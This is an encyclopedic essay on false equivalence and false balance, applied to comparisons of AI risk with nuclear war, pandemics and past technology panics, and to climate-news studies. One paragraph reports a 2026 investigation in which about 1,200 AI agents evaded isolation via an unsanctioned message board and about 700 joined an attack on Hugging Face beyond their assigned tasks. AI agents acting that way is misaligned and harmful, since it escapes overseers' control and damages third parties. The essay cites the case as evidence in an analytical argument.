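# False equivalence and false balance in AI risk comparisons

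## What false equivalence is, and when the charge is fair

A false equivalence is a reasoning error in which someone draws the same conclusion about two things because they share a trait, even though they differ in a way that matters to that conclusion. The charge is familiar from politics and journalism, and it also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), which people compare with nuclear weapons, pandemics and earlier inventions that alarmed the public.

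False balance is a false equivalence in news coverage that gives opposing positions similar weight although the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. *Fallacies*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with an invented report on a council meeting that presents a man who says a mansion is haunted alongside a councilwoman who wants to demolish it, and adds nothing else. The best-known real case is coverage of climate change.

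Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nothing of the kind has happened, so people who argue about it use comparisons. Their opponents can then reply that the comparison is false.

### The form of the error

The simplest form of the argument is that A and B share a trait, so what is true of A is also true of B. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere gives a fuller version in *All politicians are the same false equivalence* (2025), in which X and Y share several qualities, X has a further quality to some degree, and so Y must have it to the same degree. The conclusion can fail to follow even when all the premises are true, because the shared qualities may be irrelevant to it or the two things may have them to very different degrees. Frequency also matters. A person who rarely lies and a person who constantly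 lies are both liars, but nobody would trust them equally.

LaBossiere adds that good and bad arguments for equivalence have exactly the same structure, so readers can't identify a bad one by its structure alone. They also need to know the purpose of the comparison, which the structure leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that philosophers who study value often treat comparison as a three-place relation, in which A compares with B with respect to some consideration V. One career may be clearly better than another for financial stability, while the two may be impossible to rank by the sense of purpose they bring. Some philosophers hold that a comparison with no V makes no sense. Likewise, two things are equivalent only for a stated conclusion, and the same pair can be equivalent for one conclusion and very different for another.

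Suppose, with invented numbers, that two drugs treat an illness equally well and both have side effects, but drug A harms 1 patient in 10 and drug B harms 1 in a million. If every known side effect must go on the label, both drugs need a warning. But a doctor should prescribe B, because if a million people took each drug, A would harm about 100,000 of them and B about one. Someone who says "they both have side effects, so it makes no difference which you take" has drawn a false equivalence, because the fact that both drugs have side effects is enough to justify labelling both but not to show that they are equally safe.

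Even that verdict assumes that the two side effects are equally bad. If drug A causes a day's headache and drug B kills, the rates alone don't show which drug is worse. One simple method is to multiply probability by severity. By that measure, the drugs are equally bad when B's side effect is 100,000 times as bad as A's, because 0.1 × 1 equals 0.000001 × 100,000. A critic who considers only the gap in rates has found a real difference but hasn't shown which drug is worse.

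### What makes an analogy sound

An argument for equivalence is a kind of argument from analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the general form. A source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The premises support the conclusion but do not guarantee it.

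Counting similarities and subtracting differences does not show how strongly an analogy supports its conclusion. Bartha borrows an example from Peter Achinstein: "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica, but the ancient planet was probably a better home for life because cold hinders life.

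In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished "horizontal" relations between the two things being compared from "vertical" relations within each. That Earth and Mars both have moons is a horizontal relation, while whether having a moon helps support life is a vertical question. In 1785, Thomas Reid argued for life on other planets from a list of horizontal likenesses: they orbit the sun, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. That list does not by itself show that any of these features makes a planet habitable. For an analogy to support a conclusion, Hesse required observable similarities, a causal link in the source (here, Earth) between the shared traits and the trait being inferred, and no known difference between the two things in the source's essential properties or causal relations.

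Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are broadly right but too strict. Mathematicians argue well from purely formal similarities. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He based this on twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points. Bartha also objects that Hesse judged what is "essential" without regard to how someone uses the analogy, even though a difference that ruins one argument may not matter in another.

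His own account has two conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared traits and the further trait, which he calls prior association. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. For example, a geometer who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but the differences that matter are those that affect an assumption in the proof about rectangles.

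Judges reason like this as well. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The court argued that the maker owed reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably cause harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another declined to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. Both machines were equally unlike a bottle of ginger beer, but the workman's chance to inspect the crane mattered because the original duty rested on the consumer's lack of such a chance. This is a *relevant difference*, meaning one that changes whether the conclusion drawn from a comparison follows.

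The strength of the conclusion matters too. Bartha distinguishes analogies meant to make a claim probable from those meant only to show that it deserves investigation. Franklin ended his list by calling for the experiment. Reid concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose there was life elsewhere. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found his argument suggestive for that reason, whereas John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we know so little about the other planets. A critic can therefore refute the strong version of a comparison without refuting a weaker one.

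### Neighbouring errors

False equivalence overlaps with weak analogy, which is the wider category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example of weak analogy: a child with a new toy will want to play with it, so a nation with new weapons will want to use them. Someone who argues this way infers that nations share one habit with children, without claiming that toys and weapons are equivalent. The conclusion of a false equivalence is that two things are equally bad, equally likely, or deserving of the same treatment. LaBossiere classes false equivalence as a type of fallacious analogy, which seems right.

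Equivocation is a different fault, in which a word changes meaning partway through an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stock example: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second. Replacing the word with its two definitions shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. The bad argument about the drugs doesn't equivocate, since "side effect" means the same thing throughout and both drugs have side effects. The similar names also cause confusion. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Stop misusing the word 'equivocate'* (2017), Merrill Perlman criticized journalists for writing "equivocate" when they meant that someone had drawn an equivalence.

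Assuming that the truth lies in the middle is a separate mistake from false equivalence. Suppose a large trial puts the rate of a drug's side effects at 1 in a million and a commentator guesses 1 in 10. Treating the two figures as equally well supported is a false equivalence. Averaging them to get about 1 in 20 adds the second mistake. People can make the first mistake without the second, for instance by saying that nobody knows the rate.

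### Where the label came from

Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations in the 1980s, used a similar phrase in Cold War politics. She often attacked the "myth of moral equivalency" between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Columbia Journalism Review. "False equivalence" was a term of press criticism by November 2004, when Roth (2004), in *Grapefruits and Grapes*, described a technique already "known in journalistic circles" by that name. How much older the term is remains unclear. Roth meant presenting both sides' conduct as equally blameworthy when it plainly is not, and he quoted a parody in which one candidate is a mass murderer and the other a serial jaywalker.

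Journalists also apply the phrase to claims and evidence, where it means the same thing as false balance. Press Watch's *False equivalence fuels political journalism's race to the bottom* (2019) quotes the writer James Fallows, who defined it as a tendency to give sides equal time and credence even when one is true and the other "just made up".

Textbooks have been slow and uneven in taking up false equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of core fallacies from the textbook tradition, which owes much to Irving Copi's 1961 *Introduction to Logic*, includes faulty analogy and equivocation but not false equivalence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it among 231 entries, but defines it narrowly as implying that two sides have basically equal evidence while *knowingly* hiding that one side's is much weaker. In Logically Fallacious' *False Equivalence*, Bo Bennett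 uses the broad form with one shared characteristic, and says that the label is common on the Internet but that he could find no academic sources for it. *False Equivalences*, an open textbook chapter by Jarrette and Daly, tells students to ask whether the similarities are relevant and whether the two things share them to a similar degree.

Some of this untidiness affects fallacies in general. *Nature of Fallacy*, a set of logic notes from Lander University, acknowledges that there is no agreed theory of fallacy and that many named fallacies overlap. But the word "knowingly" matters in practice because it turns a criticism of an argument into an accusation of dishonesty. Under the broad definition, a person can draw a false equivalence in good faith.

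### When the charge is fair

People misuse the label "false equivalence" in two main ways. One is to treat any comparison as a claim of equality. *Necessary Equivalence in a Controversial Debate*, an answer on Bennett's site, describes people who insisted that COVID-19 can't be compared with flu, then compared the two themselves by adding that COVID-19 is far deadlier. Someone who says that A resembles B in one respect is committed only to that resemblance and to whatever conclusion they draw from it.

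The charge is also misused when a critic points out a difference without showing why it matters, since any two things differ in some way. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) notes that analogies can hold between situations with few or no concrete similarities, if both share the same system of relations. Saying "You're comparing apples and oranges" therefore doesn't refute a comparison by itself. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes sees nothing wrong with comparing them, and observes that the critic is alleging a false analogy, which takes some rigour to prove. That both are fruit is a good reason to put them in a fruit salad, but, as Jarrette and Daly point out, it doesn't help in deciding which has more vitamin C.

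The burden lies with the accuser, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy insists for every charge of fallacy. A fair charge of false equivalence does three things:

1. It names the conclusion that the speaker draws from the comparison.
2. It names a difference between the two things.
3. It shows that the difference bears on that conclusion.

The Prindle Institute's *Charlottesville and the Dangers of False Equivalence* retells an example from William F. Buckley that shows why the last step is needed. One man pushes an old lady into the path of a bus, another pushes an old lady out of the path of a bus, and someone condemns both for pushing old ladies around. The conclusion is a moral judgement on the two men, so the direction of the push matters, while a difference in the colour of the buses would not. The direction would matter much less if the conclusion were that both women might have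 bruises.

A charge can also backfire at the last step, because a large difference may strengthen the comparison. If drug B, at 1 in a million, needs a warning label, then drug A, at 1 in 10, needs one even more. In moral cases, this step can depend on values as well as facts. The Prindle Institute notes that ethical theories differ on whether to look at intent, consequences or character. Two people may therefore agree on every difference and still dispute which ones matter.

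A comparison can pass this test and still fail for another reason. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton lists critical questions for any argument from analogy, and only one concerns differences that undermine the similarity. Two others are whether the conclusion is right about the original case and whether some other similar case supports the opposite conclusion. Objections on these grounds are fair, but they are not charges of false equivalence.

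One of Roth's examples from 2004 illustrates this test. A *Wall Street Journal* story said that both parties were trying to persuade the other's supporters not to vote. It cited Republican plans to check voters' registrations vigorously and Democratic efforts to sow doubts about George W. Bush's character. Roth objected that the registration checks were meant to prevent people from voting, whereas the attacks on Bush were ordinary negative campaigning. If Roth is right about the purpose of the checks, the charge of false equivalence is fair against the conclusion that the parties were equally to blame, because the difference bears directly on blame. The comparison still supports the narrower conclusion that each party hoped for low turnout among the other's supporters.

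## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons, pandemics and past technology scares

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not.

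"Alongside" is a vague word, and people soon replaced it with more specific comparisons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* went slightly further. A month later, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, read the statement as claiming that AI is as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war.

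Someone who compares AI to nuclear war may mean that the two deserve similar priority, could do similar amounts of harm, or could be controlled by similar means. Any of these can be true without the others. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways but that the stakes are similarly high. A critic therefore needs to know which claim the speaker is making before looking for a relevant difference.

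### Similar priority and similar scale

How much priority a risk deserves depends on how much harm to expect from it and how far effort now would reduce that harm. Very different risks can have the same expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this century AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and there is a 1 in 10 chance of a nuclear war that kills 80 million. The expected toll is 8 million deaths in each case. If the chance of extinction from AI is instead one in a million, its expected toll falls to 8,000 deaths and the case for similar priority is much weaker, at least for anyone who counts only people alive today.

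So the priority claim could fail if the risk from AI is far less probable, which AI researchers have been asked about in surveys, or if nothing useful can be done about it yet. The fact that a warhead is a physical object and a model is software has no direct bearing on the claim. The sentence also doesn't say that the priority should be equal. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made a larger claim that needs more support. He called for something close to equal priority in the press release, saying that the dangers of future AI need "the same level of effort" as the world has put into avoiding nuclear war.

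The scale claim is ambiguous. If it concerns only how bad the outcome would be, it's easy to defend, since extinction is worse than any nuclear war with survivors. If it means that the two threats are equally great, it also depends on how likely each one is, and there is much more evidence about the nuclear threat. Nuclear arsenals exist, and two bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, while there has been no AI catastrophe of that size. Critics of the "on par" headlines can fairly say that nobody has established that the threats are equal, though this doesn't show that the risk from AI is smaller.

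*Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), raises a different objection, warning that equating AI with a nuclear attack invites the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. It proposes nuclear winter as a better model, because AI is more likely to disrupt global systems through slow and uncertain cascades than to strike all at once. This is a good objection to planning only for a sudden catastrophe, but the 2023 sentence doesn't specify how extinction would come about, and a slow cascade can also kill a great many people. The essay's examples of damage already under way are disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media. These are serious but far from extinction, so anyone who adopts the nuclear winter analogy because of them is partly discussing a different risk.

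### Similar means of control

People who think nuclear controls could work for AI usually propose a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have suggested one. The IAEA inspects power plants and research reactors to check that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to military programmes. Chatham House considers the agency's record extraordinarily good, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and credits it with helping to reverse several cases of non-compliance, though not North Korea's.

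In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that this model can't be carried over to AI. Their first reason is that AI is more general-purpose than nuclear technology. The most geopolitically important use of nuclear fission is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in every sector, and most of them aren't weapons. AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a physics PhD, and PhDs aren't regulated like weapons.

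Kahn and Horowitz also think AI has no input that some countries can withhold from others, as they can with nuclear material. A chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and because these are scarce, the countries that have them can decide who else gets them. Kahn and Horowitz describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which only works if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere.

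Kahn and Horowitz also argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary. A country either has them or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb has enormous consequences. AI's value, they say, grows gradually as its performance improves, which leaves no obvious line for a treaty to hold. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI's value binary too, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

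All three differences are relevant to control. They do little to weaken the claim about priority and may strengthen it, since a dangerous technology that spreads easily and has no natural choke point is harder to contain than uranium.

Supporters of controls reply that advanced chips can be controlled much as uranium is. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 for governing computing hardware because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. She also cites Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms treaties and concluded that checking an AI treaty might be manageable if inspectors focused on hardware.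 Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to this approach. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and once someone releases a model's trained weights (the numbers that make it work), others can copy them, which has no direct parallel in nuclear technology.

Kahn and Horowitz add that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, that Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. They accept that export controls delay competitors. As an input to control, chips therefore seem to be a partial and probably temporary substitute for uranium. The nuclear comparison supports controlling a key input while a few firms still supply it, but not the expectation that an IAEA for AI could contain the technology for decades.

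### Uses that don't need a close likeness

Many people who study the nuclear case aren't trying to copy its institutions. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for governing AI and found three uses of the analogy that don't require the two technologies to be very similar.

The nuclear comparison supplies vocabulary and theory for discussing AI. In mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states don't seek dominance through superintelligence because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. Borrowed terms can also show how AI differs from weapons. Scholars in the review tend to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an "arms race", because AI isn't a specific weapon.

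Another use is to learn from failure. In the 1940s, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will see similar AI proposals as unfair. Toby Ord draws a lesson from the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies got through even the wartime security at Los Alamos. He argues that developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI and count on secrecy to give them time, because their rivals would be close behind.

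Finally, the history widens the range of options people will discuss. Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and governments seriously debated plans that would normally have looked naive. Some writers on AI cite this as a precedent for equally ambitious proposals.

A list of differences between AI and nuclear weapons doesn't refute these uses. When the lesson is that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, the differences support it. Borrowed theory is more vulnerable, because it can carry over an assumption that may not hold. Mutual assured AI malfunction, for example, makes sense only if superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, which Kahn and Horowitz regard as unproven. Hatz's sample is also tilted toward works that use the analogy, because she included only those that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations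 for AI, and left out those that merely discussed whether the analogy holds. Her review therefore shows that the analogy has such uses, but not how often it misleads people.

### Pandemics

The comparison with pandemics has attracted much less argument. In the Center for AI Safety press release, Hendrycks used it to argue that it isn't too early to set up institutions for AI, since pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". But pandemics had happened many times before. The influenza of 1918–1919 killed 40 to 50 million people, and health officials could estimate from experience how often a new strain might spread. The lack of such a record for extinction from AI matters a great deal when estimating its probability, but less to Hendrycks's argument that institutions take time to build and should be started before a first disaster.

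Hendrycks has also linked the two risks directly. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks listed among the dangers of AI its use to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. The claim that AI could cause a pandemic may be right or wrong, but it isn't a false equivalence because it doesn't depend on the two being alike.

### The argument from past technology panics

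Sceptics have a comparison of their own, and it points the other way. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People feared earlier technologies.
2. Those fears proved empty.
3. The fear of AI resembles them.
4. So we should discount the fear of AI.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023) cites past fears that records would make live shows redundant and that radio would destroy the record industry, which "were clearly overblown or never arrived". ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), which announced the report, concludes that fears of generative AI are part of a predictable cycle and that lawmakers should therefore hold off on regulating it.

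The fullest account of that cycle is *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben. It describes how the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Others raised similar alarms about novels, comic books, television and video games. In Orben's cycle, the public becomes worried, and politicians take up the concern but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because no theory carries over from the previous technology. Before they get far, a newer technology arrives and the cycle starts again.

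This is good evidence that people feared earlier technologies. It's weaker evidence that the fears were unfounded, because Orben finds that panics usually end when attention moves to a newer technology, not when research settles the matter. Her cases also mostly concern leisure media and children, so they are a doubtful guide to whether AI could escape human control. Orben herself thinks it is "just a matter of time" before someone invents a truly harmful technology, and she worries that governments will be too slow, since a technology is hardest to change once society depends on it.

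*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 2014 book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who argues against a "precautionary mindset" in which fear of hypothetical worst cases guides policy at every turn. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the idea to AI. They concede that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI are level-headed, but they say extreme rhetoric crowds out careful discussion and could lead to rules that stifle useful innovation.

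Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' signs of panic include quasi-religious language, repeated allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping regulation. None of these signs shows how likely the harm is. If a danger justified sweeping regulation, an accurate warning about it would show at least one of them. Their definition of "technopanic", an intense response to a technology, also covers justified as well as unjustified alarm. In the more usual sense, a technology panic is alarm out of proportion to the harm, so calling the fear of AI a panic assumes what the sceptic has to prove.

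### How often were the alarms false?

The premise that past fears proved empty also depends on which fears are counted. A reference class is the set of past cases chosen as a guide to a new one, and a sceptic who fills it with radio, comics and coffee will get a reassuring answer. *The Doomers Were Right*, by algon33, recounts that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fears of AI doom with fears about coffee.

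The blogger Scott Alexander responded to sceptics who cite past false alarms in "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument", published on Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He argued that one false alarm proves only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. A long list of false alarms is no better as evidence if someone else can make a long list of dangers that people underestimated, and Alexander's includes tobacco and leaded petrol. The sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. That story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is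 impossible, but not that superintelligence is possible.

There has been one serious attempt to count false alarms, though it covers health and environmental hazards, not digital technology. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) consists mostly of cases in which people ignored early warnings, including leaded petrol, and an earlier volume covered asbestos. For balance, the agency included a chapter on alleged false alarms. In that chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of overreacting, and checked each against later scientific evidence.

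About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. For another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the evidence was inconclusive. Most of the rest fell into other categories, such as alarms that never led to regulation. Only four were genuine false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, the swine flu of 1976, and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease that American officials wrongly expected to return in 1971 and destroy much of the harvest.

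The swine flu case is a problem for arguments from precedent, whether they predict disaster or safety. After twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, officials noted that every previous new strain of influenza had been followed by a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines for the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths. The officials were misled even though their reference class looked far better than any available for AI.

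Four out of 88 is under 5%, but this doesn't measure how often alarms prove false, because Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of overreaction, mostly from a handful of books, and not from a sample of all warnings. They also counted a case only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk wasn't real. This leaves out the scares linking coffee to pancreatic cancer and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism, because neither led to regulation. Those omissions make sense in a study of overregulation, but a sceptic of AI risk is talking about empty fears, and the MMR scare was one. The Scientific Alliance, a critic of the agency, attacks the narrow definition in an article on Cambridge Network, though it wrongly says the review listed MMR as undecided. The Alliance accepts that officials failed to take the dangers of asbestos seriously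 enough.

So the review refutes the idea that warnings called false alarms can be assumed to be false. It can't support the agency's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, because people chose both sets of cases for a purpose.

Sceptics can still make the more modest argument that public alarm is a poor guide to danger, because it has accompanied harmless technologies as well as harmful ones. Since unnecessary rules also do harm, sceptics can argue that people who want to restrict AI should offer specific evidence of how it would cause harm. Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute takes roughly this line in *Tech Panic, Then and Now*, an episode of the podcast The Great Antidote. The episode compares leaded petrol and ozone-depleting gases with the scare over television, and discusses which technologies harm people other than their users. This is a better way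 to choose a reference class because it matches cases by how the harm happens rather than by how frightened people were. But the argument now depends on evidence about AI itself, and no longer gives a reason to discount that evidence in advance.

AI's capacity to act unsupervised is one piece of such evidence, since a radio or a comic book does nothing until somebody uses it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted with the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, even though agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

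That difference matters to anyone who infers that AI will prove as harmless as radio, because the inference assumes that people decide what the technology does. It is far from enough to show that AI could cause extinction. It also isn't unique to AI. A virus spreads without anyone directing it, so in that respect pandemics are a closer precedent for AI than comic books are.

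## False balance in the news: the climate studies, the experiments and the newsroom rules

Most research on false balance concerns climate change and vaccines, where expert opinion is lopsided enough for researchers to compare it with news coverage.

### Why reporters balance

Science writers may cover nanotechnology one week and stem cells the next, and they rarely have the time or training to check who is right. In *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (Nieman Reports, 2005), the journalism professor Sharon Dunwoody explains that journalists developed two substitutes for checking. Objectivity means reproducing each source's claims accurately, and balance means including competing claims. A reporter who does both can show that the story is fair without deciding who is right. Dunwoody adds that readers react badly when a reporter calls one position "more true" than another.

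But when reporters balance a story to signal that the truth is somewhere in it, readers tend to conclude that nobody knows what's true. Coverage also lends weight to a claim, even among specialists. Dunwoody describes a study that compared papers in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that *The New York Times* had covered with similar ones it hadn't. Other researchers later cited the covered papers almost 75% more often.

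### What newspapers did with climate change

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) looked for this problem in coverage of global warming. They found 3,543 news stories on the subject from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers (the *Los Angeles Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*) and read 636 of them.

Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Boykoff and Boykoff coded 52.65% of the 340 as balanced, meaning they gave roughly equal attention to a human contribution and to the view that natural fluctuations explained all the warming. Another 35.29% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. Only 5.88% left out the sceptics, and 6.18% mainly cast doubt on the human role. One of their examples, a 1995 *Washington Post*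 story, quoted an astrophysicist, Piers Corbyn, who predicted that by 2000 people would probably see the greenhouse theory as the century's biggest scientific gaffe.

In 1988 and 1989, most newspaper stories emphasised the human contribution to warming. Balanced coverage became dominant in 1990. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the growing politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who had become influential sources.

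Boykoff and Boykoff treat the scientific consensus as clear throughout the period, which is a weakness. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, did not report a "discernible" human influence on the climate until its second assessment, published in 1996. An even-handed story from 1991 was therefore less clearly wrong than one from 2001.

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming and found that 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to actions ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They counted this as bias too, because they believed there was a scientific consensus that immediate, mandatory action was necessary.

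The journalist John Fleck objected to this second result in *The Media and Climate Change*, a post on his blog, Inkstain. He pointed out that the IPCC describes what is happening and what to expect under different levels of emissions, but doesn't say that governments must act immediately. In his view, a story that quotes people for and against mandatory cuts is simply explaining a political debate.

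Fleck is right about this. Boykoff and Boykoff have some evidence for their view, including a 1990 declaration in which scientists urged countries to act at once, but the declaration shows what those scientists wanted governments to do. How fast to cut emissions, and whether to force companies to do it, also depends on costs and how people value them, which climate science can't settle. The evidence that humans cause warming is a relevant difference between the two sides in a story about the cause, but it doesn't by itself show that a carbon tax is better than a voluntary scheme.

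Maxwell Boykoff later drew the same distinction in a 2008 article, which Fleck discusses in another post on Inkstain. Boykoff wrote that there is clear consensus on the human contribution, but that calling climate change a "serious threat" is a judgement call and worth debating. So the 52.65% figure is still evidence of false balance, at least for the later years, but the 78.20% figure is not.

Fleck also cited Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy and argued that it was hard to blame the press for the lack of action, because polls showed that most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. A reader replied with a Fox News poll in which only 59% thought humans had played any part. Counting newspaper articles can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't measure what readers believed.

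### The retreat of balance

*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up co-written by Maxwell Boykoff, found that coverage had changed a great deal since the 2004 study, which people still cite as if it described current coverage. The team coded 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% reflected the scientific consensus, under 6% were balanced and about 4% denied or played down the human role.

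The two studies aren't strictly comparable. McAllister and colleagues included editorials and letters, which are seldom meant to be balanced, and this probably lowered the share of balanced articles. But it can hardly explain such a large fall. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* appear in both studies, and in the later one only 6.9% and 3.9% of their relevant articles, respectively, were balanced.

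The share of accurate articles varied by year and newspaper. It was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and highest in 2015, at 96%. Among newspapers, Canada's *National Post* had the lowest share, at 71%. 20% of its articles were contrarian and only 9% were balanced, and Britain's *Daily Mail* showed a similar pattern. Both papers erred mainly by taking the weaker, contrarian side, so a rule against false balance would do little to fix their coverage.

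McAllister and colleagues didn't code coverage of climate policy, so their study doesn't update the 78.20%. They cite Wetts (2020), who found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as those supporting it. This suggests that the newspapers favoured one side of the policy debate, which is a different problem from false balance. McAllister and colleagues also warn that opponents of climate action have moved from denying the science to undermining support for particular policies. Journalists can't answer those arguments by citing the consensus on what causes warming.

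### What balance does to readers

Experiments can show whether balanced coverage misleads people. Most measure perceived consensus, which is how much an audience believes experts agree.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, deliberately made the test hard by telling all participants exactly how the experts were divided. In three versions of a study with film reviews, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Half of the films had mostly good reviews, and the critics were divided on the other half. One group saw only the counts, while another also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

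The excerpts made people worse at distinguishing good films from mediocre ones. The effect sizes were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The effect was largest when Koehler made people rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it. In that version, people who saw only the counts rated the good films 88.9 on average, and those who also read the excerpts rated them 84.0. Scores for the mediocre films were almost the same in both groups.

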